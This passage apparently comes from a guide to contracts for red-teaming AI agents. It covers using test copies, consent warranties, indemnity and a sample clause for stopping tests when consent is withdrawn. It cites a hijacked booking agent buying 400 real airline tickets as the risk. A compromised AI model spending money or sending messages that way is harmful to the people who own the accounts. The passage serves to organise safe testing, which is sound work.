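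Test copies are especially useful here. A booking agent usually keeps the provider's safeguards, so it is less likely than an unreleased hacking model to break into a stranger's server. But it already has permission to spend money and send messages, so a successful attack could make it buy 400 real airline tickets.

The client should warrant that it has every consent needed and indemnify the evaluator if one is missing. Mindgard's and Superagent's forms require this when testing reaches systems without permission. The evaluator should still ask to see the consent documents and check that the right organisation signed them, given what happened to Coalfire's testers.

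> *Illustrative clause:* "The Evaluator need not begin until the Client has supplied written consent from each organisation in Schedule 6. If an organisation withdraws its consent, the Evaluator shall stop any test that depends on it, and the Client shall pay for work already done."
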